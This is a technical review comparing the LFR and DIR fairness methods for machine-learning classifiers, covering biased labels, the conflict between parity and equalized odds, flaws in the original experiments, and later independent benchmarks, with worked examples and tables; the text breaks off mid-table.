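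Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, tested the argument on data about 856 students with two sets of labels. One set records whether each student succeeded at school, and the other contains guesses by people who saw some of the student's features. They trained classifiers on the guesses, using several fairness methods, and treated sex and parents' education as protected attributes. As fairness increased, accuracy fell when measured against the guesses but rose when measured against the actual outcomes. Methods with a better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual outcomes.

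This is direct evidence that measured accuracy can fall while true accuracy rises, but it comes from one small dataset whose training labels were human judgments. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) adds theoretical support by showing that when training data misrepresent one group, fairness constraints can produce a classifier that is more accurate for the true population.

But parity does not always improve true accuracy, even if the labels are biased. Suppose that only 40 of the women in the example are qualified, and the records still show 30. Copying the records would misclassify 10 women, and so would selecting 50 women to match the men. With perfect information about individuals, matching the men's rate improves accuracy only if the true gap is less than half the recorded gap. In practice, the classifier must also identify the qualified women whom employers rejected, even though they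 are labeled unqualified in its training data.

Another approach is to estimate the bias and undo it. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that the recorded labels came from someone who tried to reproduce the true labels but was biased. Its method weights the training examples so that training on the recorded labels gives the same result as training on the true ones. How well this works depends on whether the assumption describes how the bias arose.

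Biased labels also affect some fairness measures. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) shows that parity achieved on biased data still holds on unbiased data, but equal true positive rates may not. In the first example, copying the records appears to satisfy equal opportunity but selects only 30 of the 50 really qualified women. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments in which changing positive labels to negative for members of a disadvantaged group strongly reduced the group's true positive rate and affected fairness more than making the group rarer in the training data did.

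A disparity can appear to shrink while it is growing. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately corrupted some of the labels for a model that outlines regions in images. When they raised the corruption from 50 to 75 percent, the measured gap in performance between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percent, but the gap measured against the correct labels rose from 5.5 to 17.0 percent.

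The strength of the biased label argument depends on what the label records. Defrance and colleagues consider recent US census data free of label bias, and Adult's labels likewise record income rather than someone's judgment. A woman's pay may be unfairly low, but a prediction that she earns more than $50,000 is still wrong if she doesn't. The argument is stronger for Adult if income is used to measure something else, such as ability.

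Accuracy on COMPAS is more doubtful, because its labels record whether the police arrested someone again, not whether the person committed another crime. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that finding out the true outcomes in such cases can be unethical, since it might require releasing people who could be dangerous.

### When the base rates really differ

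Suppose instead that the labels are correct, and 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men really are qualified. A perfect classifier selects exactly those people. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, so the classifier satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds. But it violates parity, with a statistical parity difference of −0.10. Each way of achieving parity introduces mistakes:

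| Number selected | Qualified men rejected | Unqualified women selected | True positive rate (women / men) | False positive rate (women / men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 women, 50 men | 0 | 0 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 / 0 |
| 40 of each | 10 | 0 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0 / 0 |
| 45 of each | 5 | 5 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.08 / 0 |
| 50 of each | 0 | 10 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 0 |

Selecting 40 or 45 from each group violates equal opportunity, because qualified men then have a lower chance of being selected than qualified women. Selecting 50 from each group satisfies both parity and equal opportunity, but requires accepting 10 unqualified women. If the decision is about a loan, those 10 women are likely to default, which can harm them as well as the lender. Wei and Niethammer warn that parity can itself lead to discrimination when base rates differ.

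Parity and equalized odds conflict more sharply. If T is the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, a group with base rate p has the selection rate

r = pT + (1 − p)F = F + p(T − F)

Equalized odds requires the true positive rate T and the false positive rate F to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the selection rates can then be equal only when T = F, so that unqualified people are as likely to be selected as qualified ones. In that case, a classifier can satisfy both equalized odds and parity only if it is no better than a lottery at distinguishing qualified people from unqualified ones.

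A decision-maker might still choose parity when the labels are correct, for instance because unequal schooling caused the difference in qualifications. The decision-maker then accepts the mistakes for another purpose, and the biased label argument does not apply to them.

Zemel and colleagues acknowledge that equality is not always the right aim. In their example of predicting who will succeed at university, people from one population may be much more likely to succeed than others. They say LFR could aim for some other fixed proportion between the groups, which would amount to a quota. But they would prefer a framework that forces neither equality nor quotas, and they list developing one as an important open problem.

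## What did the original experiments find?

Zemel and colleagues published the first tests of LFR in 2013, and Feldman and colleagues tested DIR in a paper whose final version appeared in 2015. Both teams reported much smaller disparities, usually with a modest loss of accuracy. Feldman's team also reported that DIR was more accurate than LFR at every level of fairness, but that comparison had serious flaws.

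### How the LFR team set up its tests

The LFR experiments used German Credit, with age as the protected attribute, Adult, with sex, and the much larger Heritage Health dataset. Heritage Health comes from a prize competition and covers 147,473 patients with 1,157 features each. Its task was to predict whether a patient would spend any days in hospital in a given year, and the two groups were patients over 65 and everyone else.

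Zemel and colleagues compared LFR with three other methods, which they programmed or trained themselves:

- Ordinary logistic regression makes no attempt at fairness.
- Regularized logistic regression adds a penalty that grows with the amount of information the decisions carry about the group.
- Fair naive Bayes, an early method by Kamiran and Calders, changes some training labels. It turns the most promising rejected members of the protected group into positive cases until both groups have the same share of positive labels.

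Every method except ordinary logistic regression has settings to choose, and Zemel and colleagues chose them on validation data held back from training, using two separate rules. Under the first, they picked the setting with the least discrimination, meaning the smallest gap between the groups' predictions. Under the second, they picked the setting with the highest accuracy minus discrimination. Under the second rule, an accuracy of 75 percent with a gap of 5 points (0.70) beats an accuracy of 80 percent with a gap of 12 points (0.68).

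LFR had more chances to find a good setting because the search covered 30 combinations of its weights, but only five penalty strengths for regularized logistic regression and four variants of fair naive Bayes.

### Low discrimination, but a weak yardstick for accuracy

Under both rules, LFR reduced discrimination to very low levels on all three datasets while keeping what Zemel and colleagues call fairly high accuracy. Fair naive Bayes did well on Adult but much worse on Health. Regularized logistic regression was more reliable, though it did not match LFR overall. LFR also had the best consistency score on every dataset. Zemel and colleagues think this is because the reconstruction term rewards LFR for keeping information about each record.

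*Learning Fair Representations* does not compare these results with a program that gives everyone the same answer. Such a program has no discrimination and perfect consistency, and its accuracy can be high. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) reports that 15 percent of the patients in Health went to hospital, so predicting "no hospital stay" for everyone is right 85 percent of the time. The charts in the LFR paper stop at 80 percent, so LFR and all the methods it was compared with were apparently less accurate on Health than this trivial program. On Adult, answering "no" for everyone is right 76 percent of the time, so any method on the chart could be more accurate by at most about 4 percentage points.

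It is also unclear what the paper's accuracy figures measure. Its formula is

accuracy = 1 − (average of |yₙ − ŷₙ|)

where yₙ is the person's label and ŷₙ is the prediction. Elsewhere in the paper, ŷₙ is a probability, and the paper doesn't mention a cut-off that would turn it into a yes or no. Suppose a classifier gives 100 people a probability of 0.8, and 80 of them have a positive label. With a cut-off of 0.5, it is right about 80 percent of them. The formula applied to the probabilities gives only

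0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The charts fit this reading. In them, even ordinary logistic regression stays below 80 percent on Adult, whereas a neural network that Zhao and Gordon trained on it was right about 84 percent of the time. But Louizos and colleagues, who include two of LFR's creators, define the 2013 discrimination measure with yes-or-no predictions.

The difference also matters for discrimination, because if the measure used probabilities, it compared the groups' average predictions. Equal assignments guarantee equal average predictions, so a low gap on this measure would be expected, although Zemel and colleagues found LFR's strong result surprising because it never minimizes discrimination directly. A low gap would not show that the groups had equal selection rates after a cut-off.

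A second experiment gives some support to the Adult result. Louizos and colleagues reimplemented LFR, with 50 prototypes, as a baseline for their own method. LFR had the highest accuracy and the lowest discrimination of the methods they tested on Adult, but it discriminated more than their method did on German Credit.

### Did the prototypes hide the group?

In one of two checks on whether LFR had removed information about group membership, Zemel and colleagues compared how often women and men in the Adult test data were assigned to each prototype. The largest difference for any prototype was 0.0027, or about a quarter of a percentage point, and the other datasets gave similar results.

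This is strong evidence about a prototype drawn at random for each person, although small differences can add up across prototypes. With 10 prototypes, L_z could be at most 10 × 0.0027 = 0.027. A vendor who saw only the drawn prototype could then create a gap in selection rates of at most half that, or about 1.4 percentage points. With 30 prototypes, the limit would be about 4 percentage points.

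Second, they trained a linear predictor to infer the group from the full vector of assignment probabilities. It was much closer to 50 percent accuracy than a linear predictor trained on the original features. Zemel and colleagues acknowledge that this result is specific to their way of predicting the group. A linear predictor can miss patterns such as moderate probabilities in one group and extreme ones in the other.

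Louizos and colleagues repeated the check with a random forest, which can detect such patterns. On Adult and Health, the random forest predicted the protected attribute from LFR's output better than chance. Logistic regression did not do so on Health, and neither method did on German Credit.

The 50 percent benchmark is also questionable when groups differ in size. About 67 percent of the people in Adult are men, so guessing "man" for everyone is right about 67 percent of the time. The balanced error rate would have avoided this problem.

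### Using the same prototypes for a second task

To test whether several vendors could share one representation, Zemel and colleagues removed age from the Adult records and fitted LFR as before, with income as the label and sex as the protected attribute. They then trained a linear predictor to infer age from the assignment probabilities and compared it with one trained on the original features.

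Accuracy fell by less than 7 percent, and discrimination between women and men fell by more than 97 percent, so a gap of 10 points would have shrunk to less than 0.3. This is encouraging, since the prototypes had not been fitted to predict age. But the experiment tested only one extra task on one dataset, and the predictor was again linear, the case where LFR's parity proof applies. A vendor using a more flexible classifier might not have seen the same reduction.

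### How the DIR team set up its tests

Feldman and colleagues used Adult and German Credit with the same protected attributes as Zemel and colleagues, to make the results comparable. They deliberately chose a worst case for German Credit by splitting it at age 25, where Kamiran and Calders had found the greatest potential for discrimination.

Feldman and colleagues' third dataset, the exam results of the 118 firefighters in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, records each person's race, the rank they were seeking, and their oral, written and combined scores. They grouped black and Hispanic test takers as non-white. They also simplified the outcome by counting everyone who scored at least 70 percent as promoted, although the actual number of promotions was limited.

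The experiments used 21 versions of each dataset: the original, ten with geometric repair at levels from 0.1 to 1, and ten with combinatorial repair at the same levels. The classifiers were logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and Gaussian naive Bayes, the same three as in the certification test. All three gave the two classes equal weight in training. Adult has about three times as many low earners as high earners, so a mistake about a high earner counted about three times as much as a mistake about a low earner.

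### What the repair cost

To measure the cost of repair on Adult and German Credit, Feldman and colleagues used the support vector machine and reported balanced accuracy, where 50 percent is chance:

| Dataset | Before repair | After full repair |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 74% | about 72% |
| German Credit | about 72% | about 50% |

The firefighter experiment applied the 70 percent pass mark to the repaired scores. A result counted as correct if it matched whether the person had passed with their original score, so accuracy was perfect before repair by definition, and any change in who passed lowered it. The test set contained only a third of the data, about 39 people.

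All three datasets failed the four-fifths rule before repair, and DIR could raise the ratio above 0.8 for each of them. Some partial repairs raised it above 1, which Feldman and colleagues consider unfair to the majority.

The loss of 2 points on Adult is small, but it doesn't include the loss from removing unordered features, because Feldman and colleagues removed them before they measured the 74 percent.

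On German Credit, a balanced accuracy of 50 percent means the classifier could no longer distinguish good credit risks from bad ones. Parity means little in that case, because random decisions would also treat the groups equally. Feldman and colleagues suspect the loss is inherent in the dataset's labels, and they note that other fairness methods also lose accuracy on this dataset.

But parity alone doesn't require such a large loss. A lender could use separate cut-offs for younger and older customers. This would equalize approval rates while still favouring better risks within each age group. The repair may have destroyed useful information. The dataset is small, so DIR has few quantile buckets, and coding ordered categories as whole numbers produces many ties. The experiment did not separate these possible causes.

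### Repairing for race and sex together

When Feldman and colleagues repaired the Adult dataset for both race and sex, the loss in balanced accuracy was close to the larger of the two losses from repairing for each alone, not their sum.

The fairness measure was the average of three disparate impact ratios, which compared white women, non-white women and non-white men with white men. This average can hide a disparity. If the ratios were 1.1, 1.0 and 0.6, the average would be 0.9, although one group would be far below the four-fifths threshold. The favourable average therefore does not establish that every group passed.

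### The direct comparison of DIR and LFR

Feldman and colleagues compared the two methods on Adult and German Credit. Because the earlier results used the difference in selection rates instead of the ratio, they used a matching fairness score:

fairness = 1 − (rate of the advantaged group − rate of the disadvantaged group)

If an employer selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the score is 0.8. Feldman and colleagues plotted this score against accuracy for each of the three classifiers on each of the 21 versions of a dataset, for a total of 63 results per dataset. They took LFR's results from Zemel and colleagues rather than running it again. They report that, at any level of fairness, some combination of repair and classifier was more accurate than LFR and the other earlier methods.

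There is good reason to doubt that DIR caused this advantage. Both studies tested logistic regression without any fairness method, and those two results should have been similar. Instead, the newer study's model was much fairer and much more accurate than the older one's. Feldman and colleagues noticed this and suggested that equal class weights may explain the improvement.

Class weights could well have changed the gap between the groups, but they are a less convincing explanation for the higher accuracy. They normally raise balanced accuracy and lower ordinary accuracy, because they make the classifier predict the rarer class more often. A difference in measurement could explain the higher accuracy better. If the older figures came from probabilities and the newer ones from yes-or-no decisions, the same classifier could score 68 percent in one paper and 80 percent in the other.

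The switch from balanced to ordinary accuracy creates another problem on German Credit. About 70 percent of the customers are good risks, so approving everyone gives an accuracy of 70 percent and a perfect fairness score. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) describes a classifier on this dataset whose 30 percent error rate equals the share of bad risks, and warns that predictions of only one class show no discrimination. After full repair, the support vector machine had a balanced accuracy of only 50 percent, so a high ordinary accuracy at that point would be weak evidence that the repaired data were still useful.

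### What a fair test would hold constant

The two sets of results differed in almost every respect that can affect the outcome:

| | LFR results | DIR results |
|---|---|---|
| People in Adult | 45,222 | 48,842 |
| Features | Ordered and unordered | Ordered only |
| Classifier | LFR's own linear prediction | Three separately trained classifiers |
| Weighting in training | Each person counts equally | Each class counts equally |
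| Results shown | One setting for each selection rule, chosen on validation data | All 63 combinations, compared on test data |
| Accuracy | Possibly calculated from probabilities | Share of correct decisions |

Choosing the best of many results on the test data favors results that were high by chance. The German Credit test set had about 333 people, so an accuracy of 70 percent has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Even if several combinations were equally good, one could score a few points higher than the others by chance.

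A fair test would train the same classifier, with the same class weights, on the original data, LFR's output and DIR's output. All three versions would use the same split between training and test data and the same measures of accuracy and fairness. Each method would get a similar number of attempts at finding good settings, and the best settings would be chosen on validation data. Including the original data would separate the method's effect from the classifier's, and a baseline that gives everyone the same prediction would show how much accuracy is possible without distinguishing between people.

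Giving both methods the same features is harder, because LFR can use unordered features and DIR cannot. One could run the test once with only the features both can handle, to compare the procedures, and again with all the features each can handle, to compare what a user would get.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, came close to this design when they compared LFR with their own neural network on Adult and a dataset of diabetes patients. They divided each dataset at random into training, validation and test data, gave both methods 100 randomly chosen settings, and repeated this on five different divisions. On each division, they chose the setting with the highest value on the validation data of

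accuracy − t × discrimination

for values of t from 0 to 3, so the comparison did not depend on a single view of how much fairness is worth. Their network did significantly better than LFR across most of this range.

They did not test DIR, but they found that LFR was sensitive to its settings and starting point, often got stuck during training, and gave good results only after enough attempts. A single set of published LFR results is therefore a weak basis for ranking LFR against another method.

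## How do the two methods perform in independent comparisons?

In independent tests, LFR has usually reduced group disparities more than DIR but lost far more accuracy. DIR's results are less consistent. In one comparison it changed almost nothing, while in another it nearly closed the gap between groups, but the resulting classifier seems to have approved almost everyone. Reweighing reduces disparities less than LFR in most tests, but it also loses much less accuracy.

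### The 2026 benchmark on synthetic data

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) compared eight fairness methods, including the AIF360 versions of LFR, DIR and reweighing, to see whether they still work on synthetic data. Synthetic data consists of records that a program generates to resemble a real dataset. An organization can share these instead of the real records to protect people's privacy.

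Synthetic records can still reveal something about real people, so the generators in this study add noise to satisfy differential privacy, which means that changing one person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. The user chooses ε. The factor is about 1.05 when ε is 0.05, about 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 485 million when ε is 20, which makes the formal guarantee almost worthless at that setting. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tried 12 values of ε from 0.05 to 20. Their main generator, AIM, counts how often combinations of values occur in small sets of columns, adds noise to the counts, and draws new records from a distribution that fits the noisy counts.

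The benchmark used four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, 16,337 records of people in Utah from a 2018 US census survey, and 30,000 invented records with a known bias. The classifiers were logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Angelozzi and Arcolezi trained each classifier on original and on synthetic data, with and without a fairness method. They repeated this with 20 random seeds and always tested on original records held back from training.

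On the synthetic data, LFR had the lowest disparities of the three pre-processing methods. Its gaps in selection rates and true positive rates were often close to zero, whatever the privacy level, but its accuracy fell substantially. On the invented records, LFR achieved parity for every type of bias the researchers had built in, but it lost more accuracy than any other method. Its results varied so much between seeds that the researchers left its confidence intervals out of some charts to keep them readable.

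In a few runs, most notably on COMPAS, LFR's output contained only one of the two classes, so no classifier could learn from it. A likely cause is that the older AIF360 interface relabels the data by applying a cut-off to LFR's predictions. If all the predictions fall on the same side of the cut-off, everyone gets the same label.

DIR's results largely overlapped with those of classifiers trained on synthetic data without any fairness method. In some cases, disparity and accuracy were both slightly worse than after ordinary training on the original data. Reweighing, the most consistent of the three methods, reduced the gap in selection rates with a moderate loss of accuracy, but it had little effect on the gap in true positive rates.

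Angelozzi and Arcolezi also compared pre-processing with post-processing. They scored each result by its distance from perfect accuracy and zero disparity:

score = √( ½ (1 − U)² + ½ m² )

Here U is accuracy or a similar measure, m is the gap in selection rates or true positive rates, and a lower score is better. For each combination of dataset, classifier, seed and privacy level, the researchers compared the best pre-processing result with the better of two post-processing results. Post-processing won 73 percent of the 11,088 comparisons, by an average of 0.02. That is about the difference between 80 percent accuracy with a gap of 10 points, which scores 0.158, and 75 percent accuracy with no gap, which scores 0.177. Post-processing had an advantage because it could use additional real data to adjust the decisions, but the overall conclusion was the same when the researchers used synthetic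 data for that step.

### What the benchmark can and cannot tell about the originals

All of these conclusions are about synthetic data. Angelozzi and Arcolezi plot each method's results on the original data but give no numbers or separate ranking for them. They report that several fairness methods moved the results on synthetic data towards those on the original data, though not always all the way. Noise may therefore account for some of LFR's lost accuracy. It may also have contributed to the failures on COMPAS, which they present as a sign that LFR is sensitive to noise.

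DIR's weak results may have more to do with how the researchers prepared the features. They used the same preparation for every method and suspect that it did not meet DIR's requirements. In Adult, for example, they dropped years of education, capital gains and capital losses, which are three of the dataset's few numerical columns. They grouped ages into five-year bands and weekly working hours into five bands. In columns such as occupation, they replaced each category with a whole number. DIR therefore ranked people on columns with many ties, including some where the order of the numbers meant nothing.

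The paper also doesn't report whether the classifiers still had access to the protected attribute after the repair, which would have weakened the repair's effect. The benchmark shows the value of checking whether the features suit DIR before adding it to a standard pipeline, but it is weak evidence about DIR's effect on features that do suit it, such as test scores.

### Comparing models of different accuracy

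Cruz and Hardt tested LFR on original data and on a much larger scale, but did not test DIR. They trained 11,000 models on five prediction tasks from US census surveys, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million people, and on a medical survey of about 49,000 people. The tasks included predicting income, employment and heavy use of medical services, with race as the protected attribute. They ran the census tasks once with four racial groups and once with only Black and white people.

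They combined LFR with four types of classifier and tried 50 random choices of settings for each, or 200 LFR models per test. This matters because LFR is sensitive to its settings, and Angelozzi and Arcolezi had used only the default ones.

Cruz and Hardt wanted to compare such methods with post-processing, which here means setting a separate cut-off for each group. They argue that two problems had distorted earlier comparisons. First, researchers often combined a new fairness method with one model and post-processing with another, so the new method could look better just because its model was stronger. Second, researchers usually set the cut-offs to make error rates exactly equal, whereas most other methods left some gap and so lost less accuracy.

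Their solution to the first problem is to compare models after "unprocessing", in other words with their cut-offs reset for accuracy alone. Suppose A is an ordinary model and B comes from a fairness method:

| Model | Accuracy | Largest gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 30 points |
| B | 78% | 5 points |
| B after unprocessing | 80% | 28 points |
| A with cut-offs chosen for a gap of 5 points | 79% | 5 points |

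In their original form, A is more accurate and B is fairer, so neither is clearly better. After unprocessing, neither model is under any fairness constraint, and A is more accurate by 2 points. Its scores therefore separate positive from negative cases better than B's do. In the last row, A has to meet the same fairness standard as B and is still more accurate, by 1 point. Cruz and Hardt wrote the choice of cut-offs as a linear program to allow a chosen gap instead of exact equality, which also solves the second problem.

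In each test, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate one. They then chose cut-offs for that model at every permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point, and used test data to compare the results with all 1,000 original models.

### LFR against separate cut-offs

LFR could reduce the gap in error rates to low levels, but Cruz and Hardt describe the loss of accuracy as steep. Their close-up charts for the income and health insurance tasks with four groups show the region where accuracy is high and the gap is small, and none of the 200 LFR models fell in that region on either task. Models based on logistic regression did not reach it either, so that classifier's weakness may explain why some of the LFR models fell short, but not why those with stronger classifiers did.

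In all 11 tests, the most accurate model, with cut-offs adjusted by group, matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The medical results were the least certain because that dataset is much smaller than the others.

Some fairness methods improved the underlying scores. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Two of these models used a pre-processing method with a similar aim to DIR, which removes correlations between the features and the protected attribute, and none of the three used LFR.

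The main limitation of this study for judging LFR is that it measures fairness by equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt used the largest gap between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. LFR is designed to produce parity, which conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ, so this measure can understate how well LFR achieves its purpose. LFR still loses accuracy under either measure. In theory, adjusting cut-offs is also the best way to achieve parity, but Cruz and Hardt did not test this.

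Separate cut-offs also require control over the final decision. A data owner who passes records to an unknown vendor, as Learning Fair Representations describes, doesn't have that control. The results are most relevant to organizations that train and use their own classifier, since they can either alter the data or adjust the cut-offs.

### Seventeen methods on the older datasets

In the broadest of the earlier comparisons, *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods, including both of those discussed here. Some of the 17 were variants of the same algorithm. They used Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank marketing dataset and a medical survey. Three of these datasets have two protected attributes each, which they treated separately, making eight tasks. They trained seven classifiers, including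 four neural networks, and repeated each run 50 times, with a new split of the data each time.

LFR significantly improved fairness in 71 percent of the combinations of task, classifier and fairness measure, more than any other method. It also harmed predictions the most. Across 11 measures of predictive performance, it caused a significant drop with a "large" effect in 89 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for reweighing. "Large" means at least 0.8 standard deviations of the variation between runs. If accuracy typically varies by half a point from run to run, a drop of 0.4 points counts as large, so the 89 percent figure reflects how consistently performance dropped, but not how many points of accuracy were lost.

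Chen and colleagues also ranked the 17 methods on each measure and averaged the ranks over all tasks and classifiers. A rank of 1 is best:

| Measure | LFR | DIR | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Gap in selection rates | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Gap in overall error rates | 15 | 8 | 7 |

LFR's reputation for fairness depends heavily on the measure, as its low rank in the last row shows. An extreme case helps to explain that rank. A classifier that predicts "no" for everyone in Adult has no gap in selection rates, but it is wrong about 11 percent of women and 31 percent of men. The closer a method comes to treating everyone alike, the more the groups' error rates reflect the difference in their base rates.

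LFR may predict poorly because it compresses each record into a few prototypes. Chen and colleagues instead suggest that LFR ignores predictive performance, whereas DIR accounts for it by preserving rank within each group. Their explanation is doubtful, since LFR's objective includes a prediction term and DIR never uses the labels. The study also reports no search for good LFR settings, so careful tuning might improve LFR's results.

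### Is the gain in fairness worth the accuracy?

A crude way to reduce disparity is to replace a random share of a classifier's predictions with the most common one. Suppose a classifier on the Adult dataset has an accuracy of 85 percent and a gap in selection rates of 20 points. Replacing half its predictions with "no" halves the gap to 10 points and lowers the accuracy to about 80.5 percent, midway between 85 and the 76 percent that comes from always predicting "no". A fairness method that also reduces the gap to 10 points is useful only if its accuracy is higher than 80.5 percent.

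Chen and colleagues used this test, called Fairea, to judge every method. Reweighing did best. In 77 percent of cases it either improved both fairness and performance or beat the crude alternative. They then counted how often each of the 17 methods had the best result, with ties counting for every method involved. A method called Fairway came first with 30 percent, and DIR came second with 27 percent. Reweighing had 13 percent and LFR 10 percent.

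This ranking favours methods that change little, because any method that improves both fairness and performance, however slightly, beats one that greatly reduces disparity for a small loss of accuracy. DIR's ranks of 3 for accuracy and 8 for the gap in selection rates suggest that it is often one of these methods, so it may have placed second without removing much of the disparity.

The results also depended heavily on the dataset. DIR was best in half of the comparisons on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, but in none on the bank marketing data. LFR was best in about a third of the comparisons on German Credit and in at most 8 percent on every other task.

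### DIR on real loan applications

Moldovan (2022), in *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring*, found much larger effects of DIR. This study tested 12 methods on German Credit and on 21,568 applications for consumer loans at a Romanian bank. The disadvantaged group was people under 25, who made up only 4 percent of the bank's applicants. For the pre-processing methods, the classifier was logistic regression:

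| | Ratio, bank loans | Balanced accuracy, bank loans | Ratio, German Credit | Balanced accuracy, German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 0.18 | 0.776 | 0.59 | 0.712 |
| Reweighing | 0.82 | 0.764 | 0.76 | 0.704 |
| LFR | 0.85 | 0.578 | 0.80 | 0.553 |
| DIR | 0.96 | 0.507 | 0.82 | 0.674 |

On the bank loans, DIR brought the disparate impact ratio closest to 1, but a balanced accuracy of 0.507 is barely better than chance. The profit figures suggest what happened. Moldovan assumed that the bank earns 34 percent on a loan that the customer repays and loses 90 percent on one that the customer doesn't. About 5.7 percent of the borrowers defaulted, so approving everyone would earn

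0.943 × 0.34 − 0.057 × 0.90 = 0.269

per unit lent. The profit after DIR was 0.270, so the classifier probably approved nearly every applicant, old and young. The profit was 0.321 without a fairness method, 0.319 with reweighing and 0.283 with LFR.

Part of the apparent effect of DIR may come from a change in the cut-off, the predicted chance of default above which the classifier rejects an applicant. Because defaults are rare, few applicants have a predicted chance above 50 percent, so a classifier with that cut-off approves almost everyone even without a repair. The classifier without a fairness method clearly used a lower cut-off, since it rejected most young applicants. Moldovan doesn't report the cut-off for each method, so a higher cut-off with DIR can't be ruled out.

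On German Credit, DIR raised the ratio from 0.59 to 0.82 and lowered balanced accuracy by only about 4 points, whereas Feldman and colleagues had found a drop to chance level. The results may differ because Moldovan kept the unordered features, which Feldman and colleagues removed, so the classifier had more information after the repair. LFR did worse than DIR. Its ratio was slightly lower, its balanced accuracy was 12 points lower, and its profit was 0.004, compared with 0.081 for DIR and 0.157 without a fairness method.

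Reweighing performed well on both datasets. On the bank loans, it met the four-fifths rule and lowered balanced accuracy by about 1 point. On German Credit, it fell just short of the rule, with a similar drop in balanced accuracy.

### How much results vary by chance

Differences of a few points on a dataset as small as German Credit may mean little. According to *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2023), *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2019) found that some fairness measures change considerably with the split between training and test data. Three of the six researchers behind the 2019 study had also helped create DIR, so the study was not fully independent.

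Barrainkua and colleagues measured this variation on German Credit, with sex as the protected attribute. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine, and repeated it with 10,000 different divisions. For each method they estimated the region that contains the true accuracy and the true gap in true positive rates with 95 percent probability. A larger region means more uncertainty:

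| Classifier | Without a fairness method | After DIR | With cut-offs chosen by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0150 | 0.0143 | 0.0232 |
| Support vector machine | 0.0148 | 0.0147 | 0.0230 |

DIR therefore added no noticeable uncertainty, but the uncertainty was already considerable without it. A region of 0.0143 has the same area as a rectangle that spans 8 points of accuracy and 18 points of the gap. The cut-offs in the last column, which come from the method of Hardt and colleagues, made the results less certain. Separate cut-offs succeeded in the study by Cruz and Hardt, but its census datasets were hundreds of times larger, and the right cut-off for a group is hard to estimate when the group has few people.

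A method can also have better average results without being clearly better. When Barrainkua and colleagues compared two other fairness methods on this dataset, one had both a higher average accuracy (73 percent against 71) and a smaller average gap (5 points against 11), but the probability that it was better on both by a meaningful margin was only about 0.3.

Cruz and Hardt rejected two of the standard datasets. They excluded COMPAS because other researchers had found serious errors in its data, and German Credit because it is small, dates from 1973 to 1975, and has a coding problem that makes it impossible to recover each person's sex accurately. The coding problem also casts doubt on tests that use sex as the protected attribute in German Credit, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Barrainkua and colleagues.

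### The results side by side

Every LFR result in the table comes from the AIF360 version, so any faults in that code may affect all of them. The same code also revealed group membership in the audit by Cerrato and colleagues.

| Study | Data | Measure of fairness | LFR | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelozzi and Arcolezi | Synthetic versions of Adult, COMPAS, Utah incomes and invented records | Gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and accuracy | Lowest disparity of the three pre-processing methods, large loss of accuracy, occasional failures | Almost the same as no fairness method |
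| Cruz and Hardt | Five US census tasks and a medical survey | Equalized odds | Small gaps possible, but at a steep cost in accuracy | Not tested |
| Barrainkua and colleagues | German Credit | Equal opportunity | Not tested | About as uncertain as the same classifier without DIR |
| Moldovan | Romanian bank loans | Disparate impact ratio | Ratio from 0.18 to 0.85, balanced accuracy from 0.776 to 0.578 | Ratio from 0.18 to 0.96, balanced accuracy from 0.776 to 0.507 |
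| Moldovan | German Credit | Disparate impact ratio | Ratio from 0.59 to 0.80, balanced accuracy from 0.712 to 0.553 | Ratio from 0.59 to 0.82, balanced accuracy from 0.712 to 0.674 |
| Chen and colleagues | Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, bank marketing and a medical survey | Average rank among 17 methods for the gap in selection rates | 2nd, but 14th for accuracy | 8th, and 3rd for accuracy |

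## Why do tests of the same method disagree?

DIR had almost no effect in the tests by Angelozzi and Arcolezi but nearly closed the gap between groups in Moldovan's. Differences between the datasets explain part of this. Other differences in results can come from details that papers barely mention, such as the exact measure, the software version and the columns used as input. In one recent benchmark, the choice of measure alone determined DIR's score.

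### Measuring labels that DIR never changes

FairPrep is a benchmarking framework that Oldfield and colleagues built on AIF360. It applies a fairness method to a dataset and measures disparities in the result before training any classifier. These are some of its scores for Adult:

| | Original | Reweighing | LFR | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive labels | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.095 | 0.239 |
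| Disparate impact ratio | 0.360 | 1.000 | 0.601 | 0.360 |
| Statistical parity difference | −0.195 | 0.000 | −0.043 | −0.195 |
| Consistency | 0.719 | 0.719 | 1 | 0.719 |

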